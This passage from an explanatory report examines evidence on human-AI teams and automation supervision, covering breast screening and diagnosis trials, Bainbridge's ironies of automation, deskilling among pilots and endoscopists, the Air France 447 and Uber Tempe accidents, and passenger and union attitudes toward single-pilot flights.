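In the right-hand column, the radiologist agrees with most of the AI's correct findings but looks less carefully at scans the AI has marked as normal. The radiologist now finds 840 cancers instead of 800, but the pair misses three times as many as before because the radiologist catches fewer of the cancers the AI misses. A hospital that measured only the radiologist's score would conclude that showing the AI's answer first was a good idea.

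Wrong AI suggestions can make people less accurate, although the size of this effect varies. Sánchez reports that in one mammography experiment, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's suggestions preserves their independence. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who did this corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors after seeing the suggestions, but they still sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion.

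False alarms also add up when the radiologist and the AI make errors independently. If each wrongly flags 3% of healthy women, one or both will flag almost 6%. Somebody then has to settle the disagreements. In air traffic control, the simplest rule would be to separate two aircraft whenever either the controller or the software predicts a conflict. That works well if a false alarm leads only to a slight turn, but badly in crowded airspace where each turn creates new conflicts.

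### Groups of doctors and AI models

The largest test of this idea used 2,133 written medical cases from an online training platform. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, took 40,762 diagnoses that doctors had already entered and asked five AI models to diagnose the same cases. The doctors never saw the models' answers.

The researchers combined the answers with a formula. A diagnosis got 1 point from each person or AI that listed it first, half a point if they listed it second, a third if third, and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight that reflected how accurate that person or AI had been on other cases, then added them up. Suppose a doctor has a weight of 0.8 and an AI has a weight of 1. The doctor lists only a blood clot in the lung, while the AI lists pneumonia first and a clot second. The clot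 scores 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 and pneumonia scores 1, so the group's answer is a clot.

Combining one doctor with one AI model gave better results than either alone, even though most of the models beat the average doctor. All five models combined outscored 85% of the doctors, and adding a doctor to that group still improved its results.

The doctors helped because they made different mistakes from the models. When a model failed to list the right diagnosis, an individual doctor named it in 30% to 38% of cases. Doctors named it in 51% of cases overall, so the errors only partly overlapped. The models' answers were more similar to each other, especially when they were wrong. A person may therefore be a better check on an AI than a second AI.

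Wrong diagnoses also tend to differ from one another, because there are thousands of diseases to choose from, while correct ones match. Many safety-critical decisions lack this advantage. If the only possible answers are "conflict" and "no conflict", for example, two wrong answers about the same case always agree.

The gains may be smaller in real clinics. The platform's editors may have chosen cases for their educational value, nobody used the answers to treat patients, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes for a doctor to correct, and in this study adding a doctor helped the best model least.

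Stefan Herzog, one of the researchers, said in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* that the work was "not about replacing humans with machines", but one of its results supports partial replacement. Adding one of the two best AI models to a group of a given size improved accuracy more than adding another doctor. A hospital that now asks two doctors for their opinions could take this as a reason to ask one doctor and an AI.

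### Breast screening in Sweden

In Swedish hospitals, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one that used AI. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). One radiologist read the scans that scored below 10, and two read the rest, about 7% of the total.

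The main worry was that a single radiologist would miss more cancers. Researchers can estimate this by counting interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported these after two years of follow-up.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
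|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In a breast cancer screening trial, radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than those working without it, with no significant increase in false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports 12% fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. That difference could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial gives stronger evidence that interval cancers did not rise by 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

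This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment, because it involved working radiologists, real patients and a disease present in fewer than 1% of the women. But Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that the trial tested one AI system in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, and didn't measure long-term outcomes. Non-randomised studies have found similar increases in detection (17% and 18%), according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

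The radiologists in MASAI were only partly independent of the AI. They could see its risk score from the start, but were supposed to examine the scan themselves before revealing its marks on suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to create a "beneficial bias", making radiologists more alert on high-risk scans and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. An operator can therefore benefit from seeing some of the AI's information first. The danger is that a radiologist will overlook a cancer that the AI has scored as low-risk. There is no sign in the interval cancers that this happened often, although the AI group found fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. That difference could be due to chance.

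The radiologists often overrode the AI. They were told to call women back for more tests if the AI put them in its highest-risk 1%, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they called back only 39% of these women. The detection advantage was larger in the full trial than among the first 80,000 women (29% against 20%). Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI as they found out which women had cancer, which would fit the earlier evidence on feedback.

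MASAI had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show synergy. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer because it also assessed the AI alone. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the study's radiologists read scans without seeing the AI's result, and that any scan the AI flagged went to a joint review even if no radiologist had flagged it. Two radiologists plus the AI did better than two radiologists without it. But AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported in 2023 that one radiologist plus the AI did about as well as two radiologists, as did the AI alone.

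The best evidence for human-AI teams is therefore also evidence that these teams need fewer people. A screening programme that needed ten radiologists to read its scans would need about six with MASAI's procedure. Radiologists are scarce and have other work to do, so nobody would necessarily lose a job, but the AI did replace the second reader for most scans.

The trial doesn't show that an airline could replace the second pilot with software in the same way. A radiologist reads a scan after the appointment and can refer a difficult one to colleagues, while a lone pilot may have to resolve a disagreement with the machine in seconds. Fatal airline accidents are also too rare for a trial like this one, which had about 600 cancers to compare the two procedures.

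## What does supervising automation do to attention and skill?

The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial still read scans every day, so they kept practising the skill they needed to check the AI. Many people who supervise automation don't get that practice. An airline pilot can go years without navigating by radio beacon, and the driver of a self-driving test car may sit for hours without touching the wheel. Their employers still expect them to take over when the automation fails.

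### Bainbridge's ironies

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this arrangement undermines itself. She was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, but her argument applies to any job in which a person supervises a machine:

- Designers consider operators unreliable, so they automate every task they can.
- Operators keep the tasks that nobody could automate. They also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.
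- Taking over requires practised hands, a good knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing.
- People lose all three, or never acquire them, when a machine does the work.
- Automation therefore leaves operators with a job that only someone already in control could do well.

Experienced operators adjust a process with a few smooth corrections, while inexperienced ones overshoot and have to correct again. An operator who has only watched the automation for years may have lost this skill. Operators also tend to take over when something is wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

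Operators need time to build a picture of what the process is doing. In manually controlled plants, they would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who takes over suddenly doesn't have that time, and a pilot who has just been woken in eMCO would also be groggy.

After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

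Researchers now distinguish two ways that supervision goes wrong. Complacency means checking a machine too little because it has worked well so far. For example, a complacent air traffic controller stops looking for conflicts that the software might have missed. Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice even when it is wrong, as when a controller tells a pilot to make a bad turn because the software suggested it.

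### Do the ironies apply to AI?

General-purpose AI can attempt tasks its designers never specified, so it leaves operators with fewer tasks than the automation of 1983 did. The remaining tasks aren't necessarily easier. If the AI deals with every ordinary fault, the operator gets less practice and takes over only in situations the AI can't handle.

Suppose a machine fails 100 times in a million flights and crews mishandle 10% of those failures, causing 10 accidents. A better machine fails only 10 times in a million flights, but the crews are out of practice and mishandle 40% of the failures, causing four accidents. Flying is safer with the better machine even though the crews have become much worse at taking over.

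The ironies are therefore a poor reason to reject better automation, but they do give good reason to distrust a safety case that assumes operators will stay as capable as before. In this example, an analyst who still used the old figure of 10% would predict one accident instead of four.

An AI that could recover from all its own faults would need no supervision, so the operator's loss of skill would no longer affect safety. Automatic lifts come close to this. Lapses in attention and loss of skill matter most when a machine is reliable enough that its operators get bored, but still occasionally needs them to step in.

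Bainbridge pointed out that companies install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. She argued that the computer would therefore have to use methods and a pace that a person can follow, even if others were more efficient. AI that explains its reasoning might let operators check its decisions without that constraint. But explanations take time to read, may also be wrong, and made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

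Explanations may be more useful for helping operators catch up on what is happening. A pilot who hears "the airspeed sensors disagree" can start on the right problem at once, without judging the AI's reasoning.

### More automation, worse takeovers

Experiments broadly support the claim that people who rely on more automation cope worse when it fails. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The average correlations below can range from −1 to +1, and are positive where the measure rose with more automation.

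| Measure | Average correlation with more automation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it failed | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | −0.24 | 12 |

The harm seemed greatest when automation extended from analysis to decisions, for example from warning of a conflict to recommending a turn. Among experiments that compared automation on either side of that boundary, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. However, only two of them had measured this, so the finding needs more research before it can be used as a design rule.

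Most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection of experiments reasonable but doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they regard as fundamentally different from simple ones. This is a fair objection to using the exact figures. Studies of working professionals are a better test of whether the problem exists outside the laboratory.

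### Which skills do pilots lose?

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. A colleague in the other seat followed their instructions but didn't point out problems or suggest solutions.

The 16 pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 2% of cases with the autopilot and 10% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the flying aids switched off.

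The pilots' thinking skills had held up much less well. The researchers took away the computer that tracks the route and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons, which they had all once learned to do. Only one finished without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

The researchers also secretly disabled the warning system and introduced instrument faults. In the hardest case, a blockage made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. (An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.) Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

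About every two minutes during normal flying, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when they flew without it or other guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more also set off more stall warnings (a correlation of 0.76).

This fits, but doesn't prove, the theory that passive supervision erodes skill. The pilots took the test only once, so nobody knows how they would have done earlier in their careers, and the study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation. Some pilots may be less attentive with or without an autopilot. The split between manual and thinking skills is better established, because Mengelkoch and colleagues had already found it in 1971 among pilots who trained and then stopped flying for four months.

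### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

The most widely discussed evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A common measure of its quality is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI helps by marking suspicious areas on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The centres used AI on some days and not others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Endoscopists found an adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after, and the true fall could plausibly be from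 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through more than 5,000 examinations, done before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

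| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The middle column is a reason to be cautious about the Polish result. Detection was lower with AI than before AI arrived, although that difference could be chance. Poland also suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free time to see other patients. Total examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination also didn't drop.

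van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published response with the same title as the study, suggested that doctors might be redirecting their attention. When the AI reliably marks growths, a doctor may spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing the whole bowel lining. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In reply, three of the Polish researchers described their own study as "hypothesis-generating".

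The Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill, but its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, so it doesn't refute the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss might therefore be temporary. Even a temporary loss would be dangerous for a pilot, who can't spend weeks readjusting after the autopilot disconnects.

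In an October 2026 review, Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. One study is not enough to show that medical AI generally erodes skill.

Learners may face a different problem, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls "never-skilling". They fail to develop an ability because AI does the work that would have taught it. Bainbridge had a similar worry in 1983, that the former manual operators then supervising automated plants would be succeeded by people without their experience. The little evidence from colonoscopy is more encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who trained with AI later performed better examinations, but the study included only six endoscopists.

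### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls.

The official account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

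The Airbus A330 could still fly, and it would probably have stayed level if the copilot flying it had kept the nose and engine power roughly where they were until the readings recovered about a minute later. Instead he pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. He kept pulling back for most of the descent. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

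The copilots made serious errors. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the bureau's list of causes, which includes "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". Neither copilot applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed or recognised the stall, although a warning sounded repeatedly.

But neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there. The cockpit displayed no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers treated it as invalid. When one of them briefly lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning came back. Flying's *The Final Chapter* notes that almost all of the events the bureau identified had to do with the crew's training and expectations.

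Faced with the same kind of fault in the simulator, 15 of the 16 Boeing 747 pilots let the aircraft approach a stall, so confusion about false airspeed readings seems normal even among very experienced pilots. But 14 of the 16 lowered the nose at the first stall warning. The Air France copilot's response to the stall was therefore much more unusual than the confusion that led to it. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because the simulator pilots knew they were in a study and he was flying at night near storms.

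### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was in the driver's seat. The main official source is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

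The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software changed its classification several times and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Fortune (2019) reported that the designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. According to Smart Cities Dive, the system identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 330 feet in 5.6 seconds and 70 feet in 1.2 seconds.

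The operator was looking down towards where she had put her phone, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. She had told investigators she was monitoring the self-driving system's display. The NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her, and named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

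The agency also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which gave the remaining operator more to do and left nobody to notice her inattention. A camera inside the car recorded her glances away from the road, but nothing warned her to look up.

The operator's error was serious, since an attentive driver might well have saved Herzberg, but it was also predictable. The operator had been driving for only about 19 minutes, less than the half-hour limit on sustained attention, so the length of that trip doesn't explain her lapse. The many earlier trips that the car had handled successfully may explain it better.

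Supervising the car could also be harder than driving it. A driver who sees a pedestrian brakes, but a supervisor first has to decide whether the car is about to brake by itself, and waiting to find out uses up part of the 5.6 seconds.

Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, better software would have protected Herzberg even with a distracted operator. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, describe earlier findings on attention in ordinary partly automated cars as mixed, with only some studies showing that drivers look away from the road much more often.

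### Remedies

The obvious remedy for lost skill is practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. For pilots, it matters which skills they practice. Many of the pilots in the 2014 study maintained their skills by flying by hand while following cues from the flight computer, which does little for navigation or diagnosis, the skills that had declined most.

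Training for emergencies may not solve the problem either. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better with the faults than those who didn't. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covers only a few familiar failures. Instructors can't simulate a fault that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies.

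When doctors practise without AI on real patients, they are likely to miss more adenomas. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If that is right, a clinic that switched the AI off for one patient in ten would miss adenomas in about eight more patients per thousand. Practising on simulators would avoid these misses, if the skills carry over to real examinations.

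Designers can also leave the operator an active part in the work. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets, and pilots either kept the final decision to fire or left it to the computer. They responded faster to what they were monitoring when they kept the decision. This agrees with the meta-analysis, which suggested that people cope better with failures when they still choose the actions. But routine performance may suffer, especially if the machine makes better choices than the person.

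Adaptive automation shifts work between people and machines as conditions change. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's problems to designers who fix its type and level in advance. An adaptive system might give a controller more to do on a quiet night and take over tasks during a storm. But people need time to switch from watching to controlling, and they have to know which tasks are theirs at any moment. They may also prefer the opposite arrangement. In a study Bainbridge cites, operators left most of the work to a computer when they had little to do and overrode it much more often when they were busy.

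Better alerts could help with attention. Some automation hides a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She also mentions a 1981 proposal to have computers track operators' eye movements. A warning triggered by such tracking might have made the operator in Tempe look up in time. But on Flight 447 an alarm sounded repeatedly without the crew understanding it, and extra alarms would add to such confusion if they all went off together.

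### Present but unable to help

Practice takes paid time, and giving operators active tasks can slow routine work. An employer can save money by neglecting both and still say that a human is in charge. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) is named for this kind of reassurance, by analogy with greenwashing. It recommends asking what effect the "human in the loop" has and whether anyone has evidence of it.

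This is a problem for anyone who wants to change operators' roles instead of replacing them, because the more work the machine takes over, the less the remaining operator may be able to do when it fails. The operator keeps a job, so a count of jobs would record a role change, but passengers may get little of the protection the operator used to provide.

Giving the operator more to do is a reasonable answer when there are minutes to act. Bainbridge thought that when a failure leaves only seconds, the automatic response has to be reliable, whatever it costs. If engineers can't achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system. Adding a human supervisor doesn't meet that standard unless tests show that ordinary supervisors can still act in time after months of uneventful work.

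## Why do passengers and operators accept or refuse automation?

People don't always accept safe automated systems or refuse unsafe ones. Automatic lifts were safe but had few willing users in the United States for decades. The operator of Uber's test car in Tempe accepted an unsafe system by looking away from the road.

Acceptance is different from warranted trust, which is trust that matches how well a system performs. Surveys measure acceptance, so they can help an airline predict whether people would buy tickets for a single-pilot flight, but they are poor evidence of whether that flight would be safe.

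### Would passengers fly with one pilot, or none?

Most passengers prefer two pilots, but estimates vary widely on how many would refuse to fly with fewer. For *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025), researchers at Kingston University London surveyed 312 people online about airliners with no pilot, but 93% were aged 18 to 34, so they don't represent passengers in general. *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (Stewart and Harris, 2019) surveyed 117 people in Britain about short flights with one pilot and cited two older surveys about pilotless airliners. *Would You Fly On A Plane With Only One Pilot?* (Petersen, 2023) reported a poll that an Australian pilots' union commissioned.

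| Survey | Pilots in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2003, cited by Stewart and Harris | None | 10.5% would be prepared to fly |
| 2015, cited by Stewart and Harris | None | 34.8% would be more likely than not to fly |
| Britain, 2019 | One, on a short flight | 45.9% would be willing to fly |
| Australia, 2023 | One at the controls | 89% would feel less safe |
| Mostly young adults, 2025 | None | 23% would definitely or probably fly |

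Stewart and Harris saw a trend towards acceptance in the earlier figures. The 2025 result doesn't continue that trend, but the samples and questions differ too much to show whether acceptance has risen or fallen.

The Australian poll and the British survey are compatible, although the Australian responses look much more hostile. A passenger could feel a little less safe with one pilot and still be willing to fly. Similarly, in a poll for ALPA, the US pilots' union, nearly 80% of US adults said that remotely operated planes would make them feel less safe, but some of them might still be willing to fly. An ALPA representative cited the poll in an opinion piece in Fortune (2024).

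Many people polled are also reacting to an idea that is new to them. Only 21% of Australians knew about the proposals to cut cockpit crews, according to AIPA's *Passengers reject single pilot flights*, the union's own account of its poll. "One pilot at the controls" could mean a flight with a second pilot asleep on board, as in eMCO, or a flight with nobody else who can fly the aircraft. Someone who had heard of neither might object to one and accept the other if the difference were explained.

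### What changes passengers' answers?

Public support for AI in air traffic control seems to depend heavily on whether the question mentions human oversight. In April 2025, Ipsos surveyed 1,217 British adults for NATS, the air traffic control company, and 50% supported using AI to manage air traffic and routes (NATS, *Aviation Index 2025*, 2025). A year later, 76% of a similar sample were uncomfortable with AI managing air traffic control "without human oversight" (NATS, *Public sees aviation as vital to UK economy and global connectivity*, 2026). Support may not have fallen, because only the later question ruled out human oversight. In these surveys, the public seems fairly open to changing controllers' roles but strongly opposed to removing controllers.

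Evidence of safety would also change many people's answers. In the Kingston survey, 78% said they would be likely or highly likely to fly without a pilot if pilotless aircraft had a better safety record than piloted ones. That condition is sensible, but airlines can't meet it before the aircraft enter service, because demonstrating a better record would take millions of flights. Cargo flights could provide some of the evidence, and passengers in the 2015 survey expected to see pilotless cargo aircraft operate safely first.

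Another 19% said they would be unlikely to fly even with that better safety record. They may have had reasons other than safety, since some people in the survey worried about job losses or about humans losing control to machines. But if they were thinking only of their own safety, they were mistaken, because the aircraft they refused was by assumption the safer one.

Lower fares are less likely to persuade airline passengers to fly with one pilot than some of the research suggests. Stewart and Harris asked people whether they would do so if the fare were 50% lower, and concluded that price had a major influence. But on the rough figures used earlier, removing one pilot would save $2.67 on a $200 seat, or about 1.3%, far too little to fund a half-price ticket. At that saving, even a mild preference for two pilots could send passengers to a competitor. Price matters more for taxis, where the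 driver accounts for far more of the fare. Even so, *Experiencing Urban Air Mobility* (2023) cites research in which people preferred a human pilot despite a discount for flying on autopilot.

Stewart and Harris also reported using three themes to correctly classify 86% of people as willing, undecided or unwilling to fly. The themes were the pilot's condition, trust in the technology, and the ticket price and airline's reputation. This result is less impressive than it sounds because several of the questions behind the themes were about whether people "would be willing to fly by this means" under some condition, which is close to what the researchers wanted to predict.

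Differences between countries are harder to judge because the British, Australian and American pollsters asked different questions. Earlier studies, including one of American and Indian consumers, found that people liked two pilots best, then one pilot with ground support, then no pilot.

### Do people change their minds after a ride?

Many people already ride in Waymo's taxis and driverless metros, but ridership alone doesn't show that anyone has changed their mind.

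Suppose a city has a million adults, and 23% of them are willing to use a driverless taxi from the start. If each of them takes one ride a month, the company will provide about 53,000 rides a week while the other 770,000 adults continue to refuse. The company could double its ridership by adding cars and serving the same customers more often.

Metro lines that switch from drivers to automation are a better test of passenger acceptance, because their existing passengers never chose a driverless service. Line 1 in Paris remained one of the city's busiest after its conversion, which suggests that few passengers objected strongly enough to stop using it. Some may have disliked the change but found the other routes too slow. Passengers who accept a driverless metro might still reasonably refuse a pilotless aircraft, because a train, unlike an aircraft in flight, can usually stop when something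 goes wrong.

People's attitudes can also change without any experience of the vehicle. In the NATS surveys, the share of people in Britain willing to use a flying taxi rose from 34% in 2024 to 40% in 2025 and stayed there in 2026, although there were no commercial flying taxis to try. The Kingston researchers cite work in which repeated exposure to automated road vehicles built confidence, which suggests that familiarity also helps. A good test would recruit a group that included people who had said they would refuse to ride, offer free rides to a random half, and compare the two halves' attitudes months later.

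Passengers who changed their minds after riding wouldn't necessarily be right to do so, though. Imagine a driverless taxi service with ten times the US road death rate. A customer who took 1,000 five-mile rides would have only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being on one that killed someone, so almost every regular customer would find the service reassuring. Accident data from the whole fleet are much better evidence of safety than any customer's experience.

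### The campaign for two pilots

Pilots' unions began opposing cuts to cockpit crews before any airline could make them. In June 2023, ALPA, the European Cockpit Association, the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) and three global pilot alliances launched a campaign called Safety Starts with Two, according to ALPA's *Landing Safety Starts with Two* (2023).

In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the campaign to keep at least two pilots on the flight deck at every stage of every passenger flight. This brought in cabin crew, ground staff, air traffic controllers and engineers. Unions representing nearly 16.5 million transport workers had instructed the federation in 2024 to oppose extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) and any later cuts to flight crew (ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*).

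The safety argument for having two pilots is that they check each other's work, share the load in an emergency, and can take over from each other. The evidence supports all three points. For example, in all 51 recorded cases of pilot incapacitation on US airliners in the 1980s, the other pilot landed safely.

Some of the campaign's other evidence is weaker. In the NTSB's *Closing Remarks before the Airline Pilots Association International Air Safety Forum*, the head of the US accident investigation agency credited two well-trained pilots with saving 131 lives when a FedEx aircraft and a Southwest airliner nearly collided in fog. The FedEx crew did avoid a disaster, but they were about to land, and an eMCO flight would also have both pilots at the controls for landing. The case is more relevant to single-pilot operations, though nobody knows whether one pilot would have reacted in time.

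The campaign also overstates its case. ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* claims that decades of industry research show the risks outweigh any economic benefit. EASA's study found only that the available evidence was not enough to demonstrate equivalent safety. ALPA's *Two Pilots on the Flight Deck Keep the Skies Safe* claims that cheaper fares wouldn't persuade passengers to use an airline with single-pilot flights. But nearly half of respondents to the British survey said they would be willing to fly with one pilot, at least on a short flight.

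ALPA made a similar argument for a third crew member in 1980, and a presidential panel rejected it. That is a reason to check the union's claims carefully, but it doesn't show that one pilot is enough. When crews went from three members to two, the pilots could still check each other. A lone pilot would need a machine or someone on the ground to check their work.

### Are pilots protecting safety or jobs?

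The unions are protecting both jobs and safety, and the ITF is open about it. On its campaign page, the ITF warns that after the cockpit, employers will cut staff in "the cabin, the ramp, the tower". It also points out that first officers learn to be captains by flying beside one. This point concerns safety as well as jobs, because an airline without first officers would have to train its captains some other way. It is a serious objection to single-pilot operations but a weaker one to eMCO, in which first officers would still share every take-off and landing.

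A survey of pilots suggests that their opposition isn't simply self-interest. Kranich, Sen and Pötters (2026) questioned 125 current, former and trainee pilots for *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation*, and 81% rejected smaller crews. On a scale from 1 to 5, average acceptance was 2.12 for eMCO and 1.59 for single-pilot operations.

Pilots who trusted automation more were more willing to accept smaller crews (a correlation of 0.32), while those who worried more about their jobs were not significantly less willing (−0.07). Kranich and colleagues conclude that pilots' views about safety matter more to acceptance than career concerns do. That is plausible, but with so few participants, the true correlation with job worries could be anywhere from about −0.25 to +0.10. The job-security questions also weren't very consistent with one another, which can hide a real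 link. If smaller crews threaten nearly every pilot's career, the survey may have found no link partly because the participants had similar reasons to worry.

Many pilots would accept some change under certain conditions. In Kranich and colleagues' survey, pilots said eMCO would need highly reliable automation, effective ground support and clear procedures. The Kingston researchers also questioned 15 pilots. Of these, 80% opposed removing pilots entirely, and 93% thought automation had made flying safer. When asked what would make pilotless flight acceptable, they most often chose proven backup systems.

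The unions also set conditions for accepting AI. *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (de Vos, 2026) reports that the European Cockpit Association and IFALPA want "calibrated trust", meaning confidence that reflects what a system can and can't do. They want AI to offer options that pilots can override, and they reject systems whose reasoning nobody can examine. They are also wary of sensors that track pilots' eyes or bodies, because employers could misuse the data. Their concern makes eMCO harder to approve, since a pilot flying alone would need some way of alerting others to an illness. Strictly limiting who can see the data would address the privacy concern better than doing without the sensors.

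### The case for smaller crews

Airlines and manufacturers want smaller crews mainly to save money and cope with a shortage of pilots. Some governments are interested too. *Airlines want you to get comfortable with flying without a co-pilot* (Whitley, 2022) reported that more than 40 countries, including Germany and the UK, had asked the United Nations' aviation body to help make single-pilot flights safe.

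The unions call the proposals profit-driven, and they are largely right. Stewart and Harris cite a 2017 industry figure of only $7.54 profit per passenger, so saving $2.67 per seat would increase profit by about a third if the airline kept all of it. But a profit motive is not in itself a safety objection. Airlines also saved money by removing navigators and flight engineers, and competition may lead them to pass some of the savings on to passengers.

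The pilot shortage, if it is real, is a better argument for smaller crews. Stewart and Harris report that airlines need roughly 8 to 13 pilots for each aircraft, because aircraft fly more hours than one crew can work. If a route needed two pilots instead of three, the same workforce could operate 50% more flights on it. An airline could also train more pilots or raise pay, but training takes years and higher pay partly moves the shortage to other airlines.

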